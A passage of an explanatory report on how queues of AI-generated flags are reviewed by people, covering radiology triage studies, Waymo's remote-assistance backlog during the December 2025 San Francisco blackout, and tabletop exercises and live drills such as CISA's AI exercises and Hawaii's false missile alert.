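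This agreement is encouraging but not a strict test. The measured saving in working hours is so uncertain that any prediction between 6 and 39 minutes would have agreed with it. The researchers also made the prediction after the software was in use, and colleagues could tell them only that three or four radiologists had been available. They assumed three, but with four the model predicts almost no saving in working hours. A hospital that used the model before launch would first need to establish how many radiologists are available, from rotas or by watching the reading room.

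The model also explains the time saved better than it explains the delay. Outside working hours, the formula for three readers gives an average wait of about two minutes. Reading a scan with a clot adds 12 minutes, for a total of 14, but the measured time was 45. The remaining half hour must come from something outside the modelled queue, such as other duties or slow starts on new scans. Moving a scan to the top of the list does little to reduce such delays.

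The data give two more reasons for caution. The researchers discarded 5,327 scans, almost a third of the original set, because the recorded scan time was later than the report. Staff enter the scan time by hand and may enter it later on busy days. The period after the launch also included much of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the software was not the only change.

### Measured waits elsewhere

Results from other hospitals vary widely, as expected from the model. Thompson and colleagues' Chicago paper cites three earlier studies of triage software for pulmonary embolism. One found a saving of 12 minutes, and the other two found savings of seven and eight minutes that could have been due to chance. For clots found unexpectedly on scans done for other reasons, one hospital's median time fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148, while another hospital found no significant change. These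 scans can sit in a long routine backlog, where moving up the list can save days.

Radiology Business' *Real-world use of AI algorithm for collapsed lung cuts radiologist reporting times* describes a study in which the median reporting time for pneumothorax fell from 186 to 100 minutes. This 46 per cent reduction is similar in size to the 56 per cent reduction in the Hamburg simulation, although the figures come from different hospitals and the Hamburg figure is for the average rather than the median.

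*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Liew, 2026) describes a larger reduction at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then reported the same X-rays with AI help at least four weeks later. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 to 82 minutes.

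Triage cannot explain most of this drop, because reordering a list makes some scans wait longer, and the time for normal scans also fell, from 826 to 88 minutes. In the second session, the radiologists had software that drafted reports as well as triage, and the median time they spent on each X-ray fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. They also worked from a saved set instead of a live list. The effect of priority is clearer within the second session, where critical scans took an average of 42 minutes and normal ones 88.

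The study did not test whether the faster reports were accurate. Radiologists removed at least one AI suggestion in 47 per cent of cases, so they were clearly checking. But they spent a median of only 12 seconds on scans the software had classed as normal, which would include any with a pneumothorax it had missed.

### Several tools on one list

Hospitals increasingly run more than one triage tool, and each added tool pushes scans that none of them flags further back in the queue. Mastrianni and colleagues extended the FDA model to cover this. They simulated one radiologist reading brain scans, at 30 minutes each, for patients with a blocked artery, a subdural bleed (under the brain's outer covering) or a subarachnoid bleed (closer to the brain). Software screened for the first two conditions but not for subarachnoid bleeds, which are also urgent.

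Patients with the two targeted conditions waited much less, but those with subarachnoid bleeds waited longer. At a utilisation of 0.8, the standard formula with the researchers' figures adds about 24 minutes to a two-hour wait. A hospital that simulated only the conditions its software detects would have missed this delay. More false alarms from the subdural tool shortened the wait for patients with subarachnoid bleeds, because the software sometimes moved their scans up by mistake.

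Mastrianni and colleagues compared putting all flagged scans in one group and reading them in order of arrival with ranking them by how urgent the suspected condition is. Ranking saved more time than arrival order for patients with blocked arteries, which the researchers had ranked first, and slightly less for those with subdural bleeds. It made no real difference for patients with subarachnoid bleeds, who were at the back of the queue under both rules.

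The researchers also compared interrupting the radiologist for each new flag with waiting until the current scan was finished. At a utilisation of 0.8, interrupting saved about a quarter more time for the blocked arteries. The model assumes that interruption takes no extra time and that the radiologist resumes the first scan exactly where it was left. Real radiologists would probably need time to find their place and might miss something, so finishing the current scan seems the safer default unless reading times are very long. No hospital data yet confirm the results for several tools, partly because researchers would need time stamps and diagnoses for every condition on the list.

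### When AI help makes the queue longer

Software can also do part of the reviewer's work, for example by drafting a report or summarising a flagged case. This shortens the average task but can still lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, explain why with a classic formula for a single reviewer or team:

average wait = [utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)] × [(1 + v) ÷ 2] × average task time

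Here v measures how much task times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their average, and it equals 1 for the random review times in the two-reviewer example. A few very long tasks raise v sharply, and every flag behind them has to wait.

Suppose a reviewer working alone takes an average of six minutes per case, with a standard deviation of three minutes. The variance divided by the square of the mean, v, is then 0.25. With an AI draft, she checks each case in two minutes, but one case in twenty contains an error that she misses and that later takes her an hour to correct. Her average time falls to five minutes, but v rises to 6.8. If five cases arrive an hour, the average wait rises from 4 minutes to 14.

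The result reverses when the radiologist is close to overload. At 9.8 cases an hour, the average wait is 184 minutes without the AI and 87 with it, because saving a minute per case frees capacity when she has little to spare. A manager who measured only the average time per case would see the same improvement in both situations.

AI help can stop an overloaded team's backlog from growing only if checking plus expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand, and the team uses it for enough of the work. At 11 cases an hour, the reviewer has 66 minutes of manual work every hour, so the queue would keep growing unless she used AI drafts for more than 55 per cent of cases.

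Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a busy reviewer has a good reason to check less. Time spent on one draft delays every case behind it, so as the queue grows, the efficient choice is to check only the riskier drafts and spend less time on each. More errors then get through when the team is busiest. The argument is theoretical, but a rehearsal can test for this behaviour by giving reviewers the same cases with a short queue and a long one.

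### Escalating more cases

A similar problem arises when software settles easy cases and escalates the rest. Each case sent to experts delays the others, so escalating more cases is less cautious than it seems. In the two-reviewer example, when the rate rises from 18 to 19 flags an hour, each extra flag adds about ten hours of waiting in total across all cases.

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) derive the escalation rule that minimises the combined cost of errors, reviews and delays. Under this rule, the software escalates fewer cases when the experts have a long backlog and more when its accuracy has fallen. These adjustments conflict if the software deteriorates on a busy day. Once case arrivals and software errors together pass a certain limit, no rule can maintain the required level of safety without the queue growing indefinitely.

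The rule depends on assigning numerical values to the harm from errors and delays. If a wrong automatic decision could kill someone, an organisation may reasonably add reviewers rather than escalate fewer cases. Wang and Rachev treat the number of experts as fixed, so their model does not include that option.

Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a chatbot that passes unsolved requests to a person. In their model, the arrangement can work only if that person can keep up with the requests passed on. If 30 requests arrive an hour and the chatbot can solve at most 60 per cent, at least 12 are left for the human agent. An agent who can handle only ten an hour will fall behind, whatever the priority rule. Montanari and colleagues also propose a method for learning these rates during live operation, but have tested it only on invented data. For medical flags,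 it would be better to estimate the rates beforehand from a silent run and timed practice reviews.

### Settings to try before launch

An organisation that builds such a model should first enter its current arrangements and check that the simulated waits match the real ones. If they don't, as with the missing half hour in Chicago, it should find out why before relying on the model. It can then use the model to test five decisions.

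**Threshold.** In radiology, a lower threshold changes only the order of the list, because radiologists read every scan anyway. In Thompson and colleagues' 2023 model, the time saved for patients with the disease rises as the software flags more scans, then falls back to zero when it flags everything. In a queue of flags only, such as possible guns on school cameras, a lower threshold also adds work. If it raises the two reviewers' load from 16 to 19 flags an hour, the average wait rises from 11 minutes to 56, and the true cases the software already caught wait longer too.

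A simulation of a priority rule should report waiting times separately for each kind of urgent case, including those the software misses and those no software is designed to detect.

A maximum wait, after which a flag moves to the front of the queue, works only if few flags reach it. When 19 flags arrive an hour and are reviewed in order of arrival, 56 per cent wait more than half an hour, so a half-hour maximum would move most flags to the front and undo the priority rule. At 16 an hour, only about 10 per cent wait that long. If flags often reach the maximum, it is a sign that the team needs more reviewers.

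**Staffing by hour.** At 19 flags an hour, a third reviewer would cut the average wait from 56 minutes to about two. At 10 an hour, the same person would save less than two minutes. Planners can therefore shorten waits considerably, at no extra cost, by moving a reviewer from a quiet shift to a busy one. They should then rerun the model, because waits may already be too short for the triage software to reduce them much, as in the Chicago model with a fourth radiologist.

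When flags arrive at 19 an hour, about 18 are waiting at any given time. The organisation has to decide whether those left at the end of a shift go to the next shift, go to a senior colleague, or expire. Letting a flag expire amounts to deciding that the case was harmless. *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a simulation of a deliberate version of this policy, in which radiologists skipped the X-rays least likely to show a problem and the researchers counted all of those as negative. The researchers then compared how many abnormal X-rays were caught this way and when radiologists read everything. An organisation that lets flags expire should make the same comparison.

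### What the models assume away

In most of these models, a reviewer works as well in the tenth hour as in the first. Real reviewers tire, and they may hurry or check less carefully when they see a long list. The FDA researchers assume that the software does not change how long a scan takes to read, an assumption that the Singapore results call into question. Wang and Rachev assume that all experts are equally fast and never slow down. Baltruschat and colleagues use real reporting times, which include breaks and interruptions, but they do not model the radiologist's accuracy.

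Planners can partly correct for this by testing less favourable numbers. They might lengthen review times by a fifth late in a shift, or raise the share of missed cases when more than ten flags are waiting. These figures would be guesses at first, but timed physical simulations could improve them. A plan that fails after such a small change is too fragile to launch.

The models also end when the reviewer finishes, but Baltruschat and colleagues point out that patients benefit only if the radiologist then reaches the treating doctor. A plan could cut a pneumothorax case's wait for review to five minutes and still leave the report unread for an hour.

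Another common assumption, that flags arrive independently, can fail because a single event can set off many at once, as Waymo's remote helpers experienced during a blackout in San Francisco. An average arrival rate is almost no use for predicting how a team will cope with such a surge.

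## Waymo's remote helpers during the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco at the end of 2025. In unclear situations, a car can send a request for advice to a person in a remote centre. On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across the city, and so many cars sent requests at once that the remote staff fell behind. Cars stopped in intersections and Waymo suspended its service. A month earlier, the company had announced that its remote assistance had passed an outside audit, but neither that announcement nor Waymo's later accounts describe a test with a surge of requests.

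### How a car asks for help

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it should go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service, that the car then waits until an agent answers.

The agents do not steer the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the software may reject the agents' advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

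Each request is a flag, although it concerns uncertainty about the car's own next move rather than suspicion of someone else. It joins a review queue, and a reviewer examines it and replies. When a car will not cross without an answer, a person is in practice making the decision, although Waymo stresses that the car stays in control throughout. Delay also does more direct harm here than in a hospital, because a waiting car may be blocking the road, while a patient whose flag is waiting still receives ordinary care.

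### What happened on 20 December

A substation fire caused the power failure. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage affected about 130,000 customers at its peak. The other times below come from Waymo's filing, a reply by the city, and the mayor's text messages, published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
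|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main power failure begins; it peaks about two hours later |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual level |
| 5:28 p.m. | Emergency staff ring Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
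| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stuck cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive texts the mayor that the reported locations are clear |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The company's filing adds that 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Many cars must have stopped more than once, though some news stories misreported the figure as 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo also points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

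More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but this figure does not distinguish a car that blocked a junction for half an hour from one that waited two minutes. Waymo's public filing does not give the length of the stops or its agents' response times. According to the city, the regulator receives more detailed reports, but Waymo claims they are confidential and the city cannot see them.

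*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stopped Waymo held up a transit vehicle for 41 minutes. City staff were too busy to record everything, so these figures are probably too low.

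Waymo's and the city's accounts conflict in places. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city counted at least four such incidents. Waymo also says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, yet one was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m. The backlog cannot explain that case because it began more than two hours later.

Outside experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives this as the cause. The backlog is better supported, because Waymo reported it to a regulator and its executives repeated it at a public hearing, even though blaming the mobile network would have made the company look better. Poor coverage may still have made things worse, but Waymo's public filing contains no data to show whether it did.

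### The hotline

Waymo runs a phone line for emergency services that need a car moved. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., city dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher's call lasted 53 minutes. In another case, a Waymo car fully blocked a street near a working fire. At 5:32 p.m., the city had messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold.

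The surge in requests seems to have overwhelmed both the hotline and the remote agents. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the surge for slow responses from both. An escalation route doesn't help much if it fails at the same time as the queue it is meant to bypass.

The mayor, Daniel Lurie, therefore texted and phoned Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. This got a response, but it depended on a personal contact and took up the mayor's time during a citywide emergency. It also left the city unsure of Waymo's status. The texts suggest Lurie did not learn until long after 5:55 p.m. that the service had stopped, and Mawakana apologised for the "disconnect".

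The city had run into the same fault six months earlier. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. That emergency exposed the fault, so by December it was no longer a latent safety threat, but it still had not been fixed. Many of the faults that simulations uncovered in New Zealand hospitals also went unfixed.

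### One cause, many requests

Staffing for average demand works when cars request help independently of one another. As an invented example, suppose each of 800 cars has a 2 per cent chance of requesting help in a given hour. The average is 800 × 0.02 = 16 requests. The standard deviation, which measures the usual variation around the average, is √(800 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4. An hour with 60 requests would be 11 standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen.

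In a blackout, cars' requests for help become correlated rather than independent, because many cars meet dark traffic lights at the same time. If each car's chance of asking for help rises to 7.5 per cent, the average rises to 60 requests an hour.

A bigger fleet makes the problem harder to see because ordinary demand varies less in proportion to its average. With 3,200 cars, requests would average 64 an hour, with swings of about 8. A company could reasonably employ fewer agents per car as it grew, but the same blackout would then bring 240 requests an hour to a team with proportionally less spare capacity.

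The backlog from a surge takes two lines of arithmetic:

backlog = (surge arrivals − capacity) × length of surge

time to clear = backlog ÷ (capacity − normal arrivals)

Suppose a team can answer 20 requests an hour and normally receives 16 (these are not Waymo's figures). If 60 an hour arrive for two hours, 120 requests come in and the team answers 40, which leaves 80 waiting. When arrivals return to 16 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only four requests an hour and takes 20 hours to clear. In a steady state, requests arriving at 16 an hour would wait an average of about 11 minutes for the two reviewers in the radiology example.

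The next table shows what happens if the company does something half an hour into the surge, when 20 requests are waiting.

| Action after half an hour | Requests waiting when the surge ends | Further time to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 hours |
| Double the number of agents until the backlog is gone | 50 | About 2 hours |
| Let cars cross without asking in two-thirds of cases | 20 | 5 hours |
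| Take every car off the road at once | 0 | None |

The last row is too optimistic, because cars must still drive through the same dark junctions to reach a parking place or depot. San Francisco received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended the service.

Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for Waymo's backlog. All seven driverless vehicle companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars need remote help, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

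A backlog can also make itself worse. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that is still blocked before helping the one at the front of the jam. Smith also speculated, before Waymo had given its explanation, that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. This could lengthen delays beyond what the shortage of agents alone would cause.

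### What Waymo had tested

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance. The auditors examined training and working practices and spent several days watching operations. They confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's published best practice on the uses of remote assistance.

An audit of this kind can establish that agents receive proper training and that staff follow the written procedures. But auditors who visit on ordinary days see an ordinary number of requests, and a procedure that works well at 16 requests an hour can fail at 60. Waymo's announcement mentions no load test.

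TÜV SÜD had also reviewed Waymo's work with emergency services in 2024. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) quotes Waymo as saying this included closed-course tests of whether a car recognises an officer's instructions and copes with an accident scene. Those tests are relevant when a firefighter waves at one car, but they do not show whether anyone answers the hotline when dozens are stuck.

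Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. But those outages produced fewer requests, and after the blackout the company said it was revising the rule to match its current scale.

### Foreseeable or novel

In Fortune's report, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure". He argued that Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble. He said the cars' software did not appear to have failed.

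In its defence, Waymo cited the "sheer scale" of the outage, and later told the regulator that the combination of circumstances was a "novel challenge". This explanation has some merit, since the blackout hit nearly a third of the city and 911 calls rose to about 40 per cent above the daily average. Stopping a taxi service at the first dark traffic signal would also strand passengers, and Waymo says its cars coped for several hours.

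Koopman's argument is still stronger. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that California "loses power all the time" (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo designed its cars to ask for help at some dark signals, so it could have predicted that a large blackout would produce many requests. It also had warning on the day, because its own facilities lost power two hours before the surge. After requests began to climb, Waymo took nearly another hour to suspend the service.

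### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for spikes in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a product director, said in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars at dark lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out" to an agent.

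This addresses the cause of the surge, but it also removes a human check from some crossings, so Waymo needs to show that the cars cross safely without it. The human check is also imperfect. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the communication failures. It said it had given its hotline staff more training, introduced a system for prioritising problems, and improved its staffing for major incidents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. He also would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to the cars' software, as the fire and emergency departments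 had recommended.

On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks show caused severe traffic jams, and ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded. Some ran out of power and needed towing. According to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), a line of cars sat behind a disabled one instead of driving round it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. These reports do not show whether the remote agents fell behind again, but an alert for dark traffic lights would not have helped.

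Lurie then wrote to California's transportation secretary that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed" that night, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He asked for working overrides and proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents.

### A surge exercise

A queue simulation is the easiest way to start. Planners would take the requests from an ordinary day and raise the share of cars requesting help until waiting times pass an agreed limit. In the example with 800 cars, the queue grows indefinitely once more than 2.5 per cent of them request help in an hour. A planner who knew how often cars request help at dark traffic signals could then check whether a blackout would push requests above that rate.

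The company should next test real agents. One group would keep serving the live fleet while another answered recorded requests, which would triple in number without warning to the shift supervisor. During this surge, several city dispatchers would call the hotline at once with scripted reports. One simulated problem might be a car that is blocking an ambulance and whose request is 80th in the queue, to test whether anyone connects the dispatcher's call with that request and answers it first. Another might be a power failure at the depot where the cars are supposed to go.

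Observers would time how long it takes for someone to notice the surge, for extra agents to start work, for an authorized person to suspend the service, and for the city to hear about it. A state law already sets the pass mark for the hotline by requiring driverless car companies, from 1 July 2026, to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

Neither method shows how cars obstruct one another. To test this, Waymo could send a dozen cars through dark signals on a closed course, withhold the agents' answers, and then have firefighters try to move the cars by hand. After the blackout, Koopman suggested similar drills, with city officials taking part in mock disasters at Waymo's testing sites.

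The organisers should vary the cause of the requests as well as their number. A company that rehearsed only blackouts could pass the rehearsal and still be unprepared for a fireworks crowd, an earthquake or a failed mobile network. One session could start with a surge whose cause the staff have to work out.

In October 2025, before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. San Francisco has since asked the state to make companies write emergency plans and test them with public agencies, in tabletop exercises and, if an agency requests it, on the road. A tabletop exercise could have established who had the authority to suspend Waymo's service and who would tell the mayor, though it could not have measured the company's backlog.

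## Tabletop exercises and live drills: CISA's AI incidents and Hawaii's missile alert

A tabletop exercise needs only a meeting room and a few hours, and it can settle who has the authority to act on a flag. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two on security incidents involving AI. But participants in a tabletop only say what they would do, so an organisation also needs live drills on real equipment, even though these can set off a real alert by mistake. In January 2018, emergency staff in Hawaii were practising for a missile attack when one of them took the drill for a real attack and sent the whole state a warning that was not corrected for 38 minutes.

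### Building a tabletop exercise

Planners start with objectives. Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) recommend using the exercise to check a plan's content, the roles it assigns and how the people in those roles depend on one another. Their handbook from the US standards agency NIST, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, covers computer emergencies, but the method suits any plan in which people pass a case on. For a flagging system, "the night shift reaches a decision on every flag within 15 minutes" is a better objective than "test the escalation procedure", because an observer can tell whether the group met it.

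Participants should be the people with a role in the plan. Grance and colleagues advise training them in those roles first, then having senior managers and operational staff practise separately before they practise together. The joint session matters most for flags, since escalation usually runs from one group to the other. A simple exercise takes at least a month to plan and a complex one at least three months, while the session typically lasts two to eight hours.

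The next step is to write the scenario. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes national guidance, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), with templates that any organisation can fill in. HSEEP's *Situation Manual* (2020) divides the scenario into modules and gives events a date and a time. The time matters because a flag at three in the morning reaches different people from one at noon.

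The facilitator advances the scenario by introducing new events, called injects. For larger exercises, HSEEP's *Exercise Plan* (2020) provides for a master list of scripted events and for simulators, who follow the list and play outsiders such as reporters or relatives.

A facilitator cannot lead a discussion and write everything down, so observers should take notes. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) tells them to do this as participants discuss actions and make decisions. Afterwards, the group holds a debriefing, often called a hotwash, about what went well and what needs to change. The organisers combine the points raised there with the observers' notes in an after-action report.

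Some findings come from planning an exercise, before it begins. CISA's national cyber exercise in 2024 simulated attacks on cloud data, mainly affecting food and agriculture. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) draws on findings from planning, as well as observation and questionnaires. In a smaller exercise, a planner writing an inject about an unanswered call has to look up whom to call next, and may find that nobody is listed.

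FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) pairs the report with an improvement plan, in which the organisation tracks each correction until it is complete. Each correction needs a named owner and a date. An entry such as "Improve communication with the night team" makes nobody responsible. If the plan instead says that Ms Patel will add the night team's number to the contact list by Friday, a colleague can check that day whether she has done it. Without such follow-up, an exercise may change little, as the New Zealand hospitals found.

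### CISA's AI exercises

CISA held its first AI exercise in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. The companies included Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks (CyberScoop, 2024). The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense also took part, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

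Both CISA exercises skipped the review of flags and rehearsed a later handoff, in which a company that has found an incident must decide whom in government to tell, how soon and in how much detail. A company cannot rehearse this handoff alone, and the NIST handbook does not cover it because Grance and colleagues limited their advice to exercises within a single organisation.

According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to learn what information companies and government could usefully share about an AI incident, and how companies respond to one that unfolds in several stages. They also looked for weaknesses in the response plans of both industry and government.

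CISA planned to put the lessons into a playbook of agreed procedures for working together on AI security incidents. It used the second exercise to test a draft with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. Testing the draft this way makes sense because people who did not write a procedure are more likely to notice where it is unclear.

On its web page for the series, CISA offers the scenarios to other organisations but does not report which gaps in information sharing participants found. CISA did publish its findings from Cyber Storm IX. A similar account of the AI exercises would help a company more than the scenarios alone, because the company could check its own plans for the same gaps.

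In the first exercise, 50 people sharing the four hours equally would each have had less than five minutes to speak. That is enough time to discover that a company and an agency have different ideas about what to report, but a company would probably need a smaller exercise of its own to find a fault in its night rota.

### A worked exercise with four injects

A hypothetical water company is about to launch software that flags unusual sensor readings at its treatment works. A control room operator will review the flags. The originating team is the staff at the works. Under the written plan, only the duty manager can stop the supply, and each flag must be decided within 15 minutes.

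The company holds a two-hour tabletop exercise with two operators, the shift leader from the works, the duty manager, a press officer and someone from the local health authority. The participants estimate how long each action would take, and an observer adds up the minutes.

| Scenario time | Inject | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | **Ambiguous flag.** One sensor shows chlorine at half its normal level, but the next sensor downstream looks normal. | By 2:25, the operator dismisses the flag, acts on it or escalates it, and names the evidence behind her choice. |
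| 2:30 a.m. | **No answer.** The software raises another flag at the same works. The operator has left her desk, and the facilitator tells her to stay silent. | Someone else explains how they would learn of the waiting flag, takes it by 2:45, and reads the next telephone number aloud from the list that staff really use. |
| 2:50 a.m. | **Disputed flag.** The shift leader says that a technician cleaned the sensor that afternoon and the reading is wrong. He objects to stopping the supply. | Before any discussion, everyone writes down who has the final say. All six name the duty manager, who then decides whether the supply continues and which test will settle the dispute. |
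| 3:40 a.m. | **Cancellation.** A hand test finds normal chlorine. The duty manager has already warned the hospital, the police and local radio. | The group writes the stand-down message, names its sender and lists its recipients. The list includes everyone on the observer's record of people warned, and the sender has a way to confirm that each one has received it. |

More than one decision can meet the first criterion. When two sensors disagree, a competent operator might reasonably send someone to take a sample or ring the duty manager at once. Answering "I'd keep an eye on it" fails, because it leaves the flag open with nobody committed to doing anything.

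In the second inject, the other participants know about the flag only because the facilitator has just read it out, so they have to say how they would have learned of it on a real night, such as from an alarm on a second screen. If the silent operator was the only person who could have seen the flag, the company has found a serious fault and should not launch the system until the fault is fixed.

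The written answers in the third inject prevent one confident person from answering for everyone, a risk in the CONCERN group session. If two people name the shift leader and four name the duty manager, the after-action report should record the disagreement and assign one manager to resolve it before launch. The same six people should then repeat the inject.

From the start of the exercise, the observer has to list everyone participants say they would tell, so that the cancellation can reach all of them. If a press officer mentions at 2:55 that she would "give the council a quick ring", the council goes on the list. Leaving it out of the stand-down would repeat, in the exercise, the kind of failure that followed a cancelled gun alert at a Baltimore County school.

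### What a discussion cannot test

CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2021) describes a tabletop exercise as informal and stress-free. This helps people admit when they don't know something, but it also means that participants only imagine making phone calls and assume that every call gets through.

Suppose a warning has to pass through five people in turn, each with a 90 per cent chance of being reachable at night. If these chances are independent, the warning has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of reaching the end of the chain. In a tabletop exercise, all five people are sitting at the same table, so the chain appears to work every time. Participants also tend to underestimate how long the calls would take, because they picture someone answering on the second ring.

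Grance and colleagues describe two kinds of exercise that go further. A functional exercise is much like a physical simulation. A test measures whether a system works in conditions as close as possible to normal operation. One of their examples is checking whether staff can complete a chain of telephone calls within a set time.

FEMA recommends building up to such exercises over several years, each more complex than the last. The water company could move faster. A week after the tabletop exercise, it could ring the duty manager's number at two in the morning, then send a clearly labelled stand-down message to the hospital, the police and the radio station and count the replies. It should also rehearse a surge of flags like the one that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout.

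### A drill that staff took for an attack

A live drill uses the real equipment, so a mistake in the drill can have real effects. The Hawaii case shows how this can happen. A person at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency chose the missile warning from a menu and sent it. The case did not involve an automated flagging system, and no detector had reported a missile.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated. James Wiley, one of its lawyers, presented the preliminary findings two and a half weeks later. Wiley (2018) explains in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* that the drill started with a mock call from US Pacific Command, the regional military headquarters, and ended when an officer sent a test message to the FEMA gateway that distributes public alerts. The message was never meant to go further than the gateway.

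On the morning of 13 January, the midnight shift supervisor decided to run the drill without warning as the day shift took over. The supervisor chose that moment because an attack during a shift change would be hard to handle. The day supervisor heard about the plan only minutes beforehand and thought the drill was for the departing officers, so nobody was supervising the three day officers when the call came.

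The midnight supervisor played them a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between, it departed from the approved script and used the wording of a real missile alert, including "this is not a drill". Two minutes later, one officer sent the live alert. He later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the attack was real. The others in the room understood it was an exercise.

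The software did little to stop him. It listed live and test alerts in one menu, under the same login, and showed the same prompt for both: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" He did not need a colleague's approval.

The officer refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, and Wiley said at the time that they could not fully judge his account. He might have known it was a drill and chosen the live alert by accident. The final report accepted his version and, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, named his failure to hear or understand that the exercise was a test as the primary human error. This seems harsh, given that his supervisor had played him a recording that contradicted itself.

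The two explanations call for different remedies. Clearer software would help an officer who meant to send a test, but not one who believed missiles were coming, because he would have chosen the live alert from any menu. Requiring a colleague's approval would guard against both errors.

### Thirty-eight minutes

The agency knew almost at once that the alert was false, but the people trying to cancel it had no procedure for doing so.

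| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds the alarm, the first sign in the room that the public has received it |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:10 | The agency tells Pacific Command and the Honolulu police that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel further transmission of the alert |
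| 8:13 to 8:26 | Staff contact county agencies and broadcasters, while calls from the public clog the telephone lines |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor, who did not know his Twitter password, shares the agency's post |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction |
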